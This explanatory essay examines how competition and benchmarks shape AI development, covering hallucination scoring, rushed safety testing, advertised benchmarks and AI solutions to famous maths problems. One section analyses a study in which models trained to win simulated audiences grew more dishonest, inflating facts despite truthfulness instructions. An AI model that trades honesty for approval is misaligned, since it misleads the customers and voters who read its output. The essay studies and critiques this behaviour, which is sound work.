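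Artificial Analysis now also penalizes wrong guesses in its overall ranking. Raschka gives the weights as 10% for accuracy on this test and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Although accuracy counts twice as much, wild guessing is no longer rewarded. A model that knows 60% of the answers and declines to answer the rest would get 6 + 5 = 11 of these 15 points. If it guessed at all the rest and got a tenth of them right, it would get 6.4. Even an occasional guess would raise this model's score only if it were more than 56% likely to be right.

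Users can't easily spot a model's wrong answers by looking for doubt in its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "probably". Hedges were more common in wrong answers than in correct ones, but 40% of the answers without a hedge were wrong.

### Training a model to win an audience

Honesty can also suffer when developers train a model directly to beat a competitor. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

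The researchers then trained the model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In the variant shown below, it also learned to predict what the audience would think of each version. They tested the trained models against the untrained ones on new material, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. They also had GPT-4o check every message against its source.

| Task and model | Win rate | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
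|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language, which the researchers also counted as harmful, became more common in both models' campaign statements.

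The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than this. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is correct for Qwen but means about 49 false posts in 1,024 instead of 17. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Two results in the table also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but gained almost nothing, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more truthful.

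The experiment provides little evidence about rivalry itself, because the two versions in each training contest came from the same model. A company with no competitors could get the same result by training its model to please customers. The audience was also simulated, although El and Zou showed some of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. None of these people bought the product and found out that the description was wrong, so the experiment leaves out the loss of repeat customers.

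### What developers choose to advertise

A launch announcement shows which qualities the developer wants customers to compare. Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks from announcements in 2025, and none tested for safety or bias. For example, none measured how well a model resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

Mathematics was much more prominent. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, was the most popular benchmark and appeared in nearly half of the announcements the researchers analysed. They classified ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part.

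The study by Baack and colleagues shows that developers were not competing for customers on published safety scores, so a developer that made its model safer could expect little help from the comparisons in its own announcement. It doesn't show that developers had stopped testing for safety. They usually report those tests in model cards, longer technical documents that the study left out because fewer members of the public read them.

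Publicity can also change a benchmark's purpose. Researchers made GPQA to provide difficult questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, but developers quote the scores as evidence of how much their models know. Developers also describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning or, in xAI's case, "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

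### Time for safety testing

If safety brings little publicity and a late launch loses customers, competition could lead developers to spend less time on testing. Suppose a hidden fault would cost a developer $100 million, and successive weeks of testing have a 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% chance of finding it. Those weeks are worth $40 million, $20 million, $10 million and $5 million to the developer. If each week of delay costs it $8 million, it tests for three weeks. If a rival is about to launch and each week costs $15 million, it stops after two. If the fault would also cost the public $300 million, all four weeks would be worthwhile for the developer and the public combined in either case.

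Press reports suggest that OpenAI has rushed some of its safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week before a launch date it had already set. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days for work that used to take months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said the company had allowed six months for those tests, and that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter tests. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

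Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. The delay in publishing the card doesn't prove that the testing was late.

Developers have also said that their precautions depend partly on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and ensure it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

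Companies under competitive pressure sometimes still protect qualities the score leaves out. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first downloadable language model in years to run more safety tests, although Chinese rivals were releasing strong models of that kind. It released the model in August.

Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, since a program can now run in an hour what once took a team weeks. No outsider knows how many faults the shorter tests missed, and the reports rely heavily on unnamed staff at one company. Judging by the reports, competition has probably cut the time for testing on some occasions, but they don't show how much this reduced safety.

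Haste may also affect ordinary evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI kept changing Astra's published results after launch. Correcting a number is better than leaving it wrong, but customers who read the announcement on the first day saw different figures.

### Famous problems as benchmarks

In 2026 AI developers began competing to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Their results serve partly as advertising. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra presents two new results on the gaps between prime numbers alongside the model's records on scientific benchmarks.

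Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September 2026 called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving them is only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is to understand why things are true. They also said that treating the problems as a benchmark harms the subject.

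Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of a proxy. Hardly anyone needed to know that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s mattered to mathematicians mainly because it connected two distant areas of the subject and gave them methods they could use elsewhere. A long proof that a computer has checked but nobody understands would settle the same question but might teach mathematicians very little.

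The declaration came three days after OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's requests to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that the speeds can become infinite even without an outside force.

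Outsiders can't easily settle who had the idea first, because they can't see what information OpenAI's staff and models had. Checking the proofs doesn't help, since both can be correct either way. Mathematicians usually discuss unfinished work with one another, though no benchmark gives credit for sharing ideas early. The dispute may discourage them from doing so, because a company with thousands of AI agents might finish the work first.

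There is still a good case for such targets, because an unsolved problem is much harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, and a proof is useful even if the company that paid for it only wanted publicity. Mathematicians have set themselves problems for the same reasons. David Hilbert published a list of 23 in 1900, and a century later the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes.

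Those prizes have not prevented arguments over credit either. Grigori Perelman turned down the Clay prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, saying that Richard Hamilton had contributed as much as he had. But the institute pays only if a solution has appeared in a suitable publication and mathematicians still generally accept it two years later. The delay gives them time to study the argument and work out whose ideas it used, whereas an AI developer gets much of its publicity on the day it announces a result.
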